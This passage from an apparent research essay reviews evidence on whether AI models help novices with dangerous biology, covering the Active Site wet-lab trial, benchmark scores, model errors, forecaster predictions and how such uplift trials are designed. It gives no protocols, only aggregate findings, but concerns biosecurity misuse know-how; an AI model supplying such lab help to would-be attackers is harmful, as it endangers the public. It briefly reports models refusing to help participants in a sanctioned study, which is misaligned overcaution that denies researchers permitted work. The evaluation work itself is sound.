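Long-Form Virology was the only set with no gain. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so the models had less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, and some models refused to help. The result is therefore hard to interpret, but it fits the idea that models help novices largely by finding the right information.

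Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including the VCT, where the experts scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per VCT question, while the experts had at most 30.

Many of the novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answers. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models beat the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped using it early.

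The novices also had trouble judging whether their answers were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35% of the time.

### Why the laboratory results were so much weaker

The obvious explanation is manual skill, which the written tests don't measure. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how a technique should look.

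But the trial also gives reason to doubt that manual skill was the main barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The cell culture result partly supports them, although the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and hourly pay, which an attacker would have to arrange alone or do without.

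Wrong advice from the models is another explanation. The most direct evidence for it comes from a November 2026 re-analysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the model group had requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

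According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others and then used the wrong ones. Others had chosen the right pieces but an unsuitable way of joining them. Only 29 people had a combination that could have worked, so at most 12 in 29 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on stage, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The rate would probably have been lower if all 56 had chosen correctly, since those who did may also have worked more carefully. Even so, about half of the people who requested materials had failed before their manual skill could matter.

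Hong and colleagues had reported the same problem in less detail. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although the model group made its first requests sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to request the right things.

Some of the bad advice may have resulted from poor prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that poor prompts reduced the performance of mid-2025 models much more than that of 2026 models. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask whether cells look healthy. However, people who used models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide any benefit.

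The models have also improved. GPT-5 arrived only about three quarters of the way through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the DNA task. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, which many of the trial's participants nearly had.

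Even in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had stronger evidence that models help novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The report also says that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This second finding is evidence of uplift only if similar novices without models fail more often, and some of Active Site's internet group succeeded too.

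Model error is the explanation with the best direct evidence and the one that better models are most likely to remove. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Only another trial could show how much of the barrier remains when the model's advice is correct.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

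| | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual completion rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly all the forecasters were too optimistic about the novices, and the virologists were the most optimistic. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was at first. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

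The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters changed their estimate only slightly, even though the result had greatly surprised them. This was reasonable, because novices working with a chatbot are only one possible cause of an outbreak, and a trial with so little statistical power shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk.

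The forecasters may have adjusted too much in their predictions of future trials. For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast for the model group was 7%, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is narrow, given that the original trial could only place the rate between about 2% and 13% and tested models that have since been replaced. For a repeat in 2030, the median forecast was 11%.

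### Fitting trials to the pace of releases

In a post for METR, a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial points out that it took eight weeks to run and over a year to set up, while developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Companies released four leading models while the trial was under way. The researcher therefore proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether people are still correctly interpreting the results of the quick tests that developers run on every model.

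Such a schedule is safe only if a developer can undo its decision. When a trial shows that a commercial model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them within weeks if it has already built and tested them, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs of two benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models may exceed its expert score within months. Staff were a greater constraint on the trial than money, since it needed a dedicated team of four. Much of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is cheap, but adding the hundreds of participants needed to detect a doubling would be harder.

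The post also warns that trials can mislead in either direction. A trial could miss gains that appear later, because participants may take months to learn to use a new model well, and other companies may build tools that make it easier to use. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and let participants practise the stages separately, so finishing its tasks was easier than completing a real project.

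### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think that trials with novices test the wrong people. Someone with laboratory experience knows what to ask, can often recognise a wrong answer and can act on a right one. A new model will therefore probably help trained people first, and by the time it clearly helps novices, it may have been helping these more dangerous users for years.

The main reply is that there are far more novices. The expected number of successful attacks from a group is the number of people in it multiplied by the share who would try and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If novices outnumber trained biologists by a thousand to one and the same share of each group would try, a biologist would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. That is possible while a novice's chance is close to zero, but a small rise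 in that chance could make novices the more dangerous group.

There is little direct evidence on how much AI helps trained people, and most of it concerns written work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) notes that uplift may depend on how much users already know. It describes an early OpenAI study in which 50 experts and 50 students planned steps towards a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a later Anthropic trial, biologists with PhDs scored about twice as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

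Neither study shows what trained people can do in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This suggests that part of the gap between written and practical results also exists for professionals. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about professionals. Prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much models helped participants with cell culture, but all of them were close to beginners.

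A trial with experts would be harder to run. Experts are scarce, and they differ so much in skill that two small groups could be unequal by chance. Researchers could have each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, but they would need pairs of equally difficult tasks. They would also need a way to measure success. A machine can count how many of a novice's cells are alive, but to find out whether an expert's new design would work, researchers would need the judgment of other experts or an experiment too dangerous to run.
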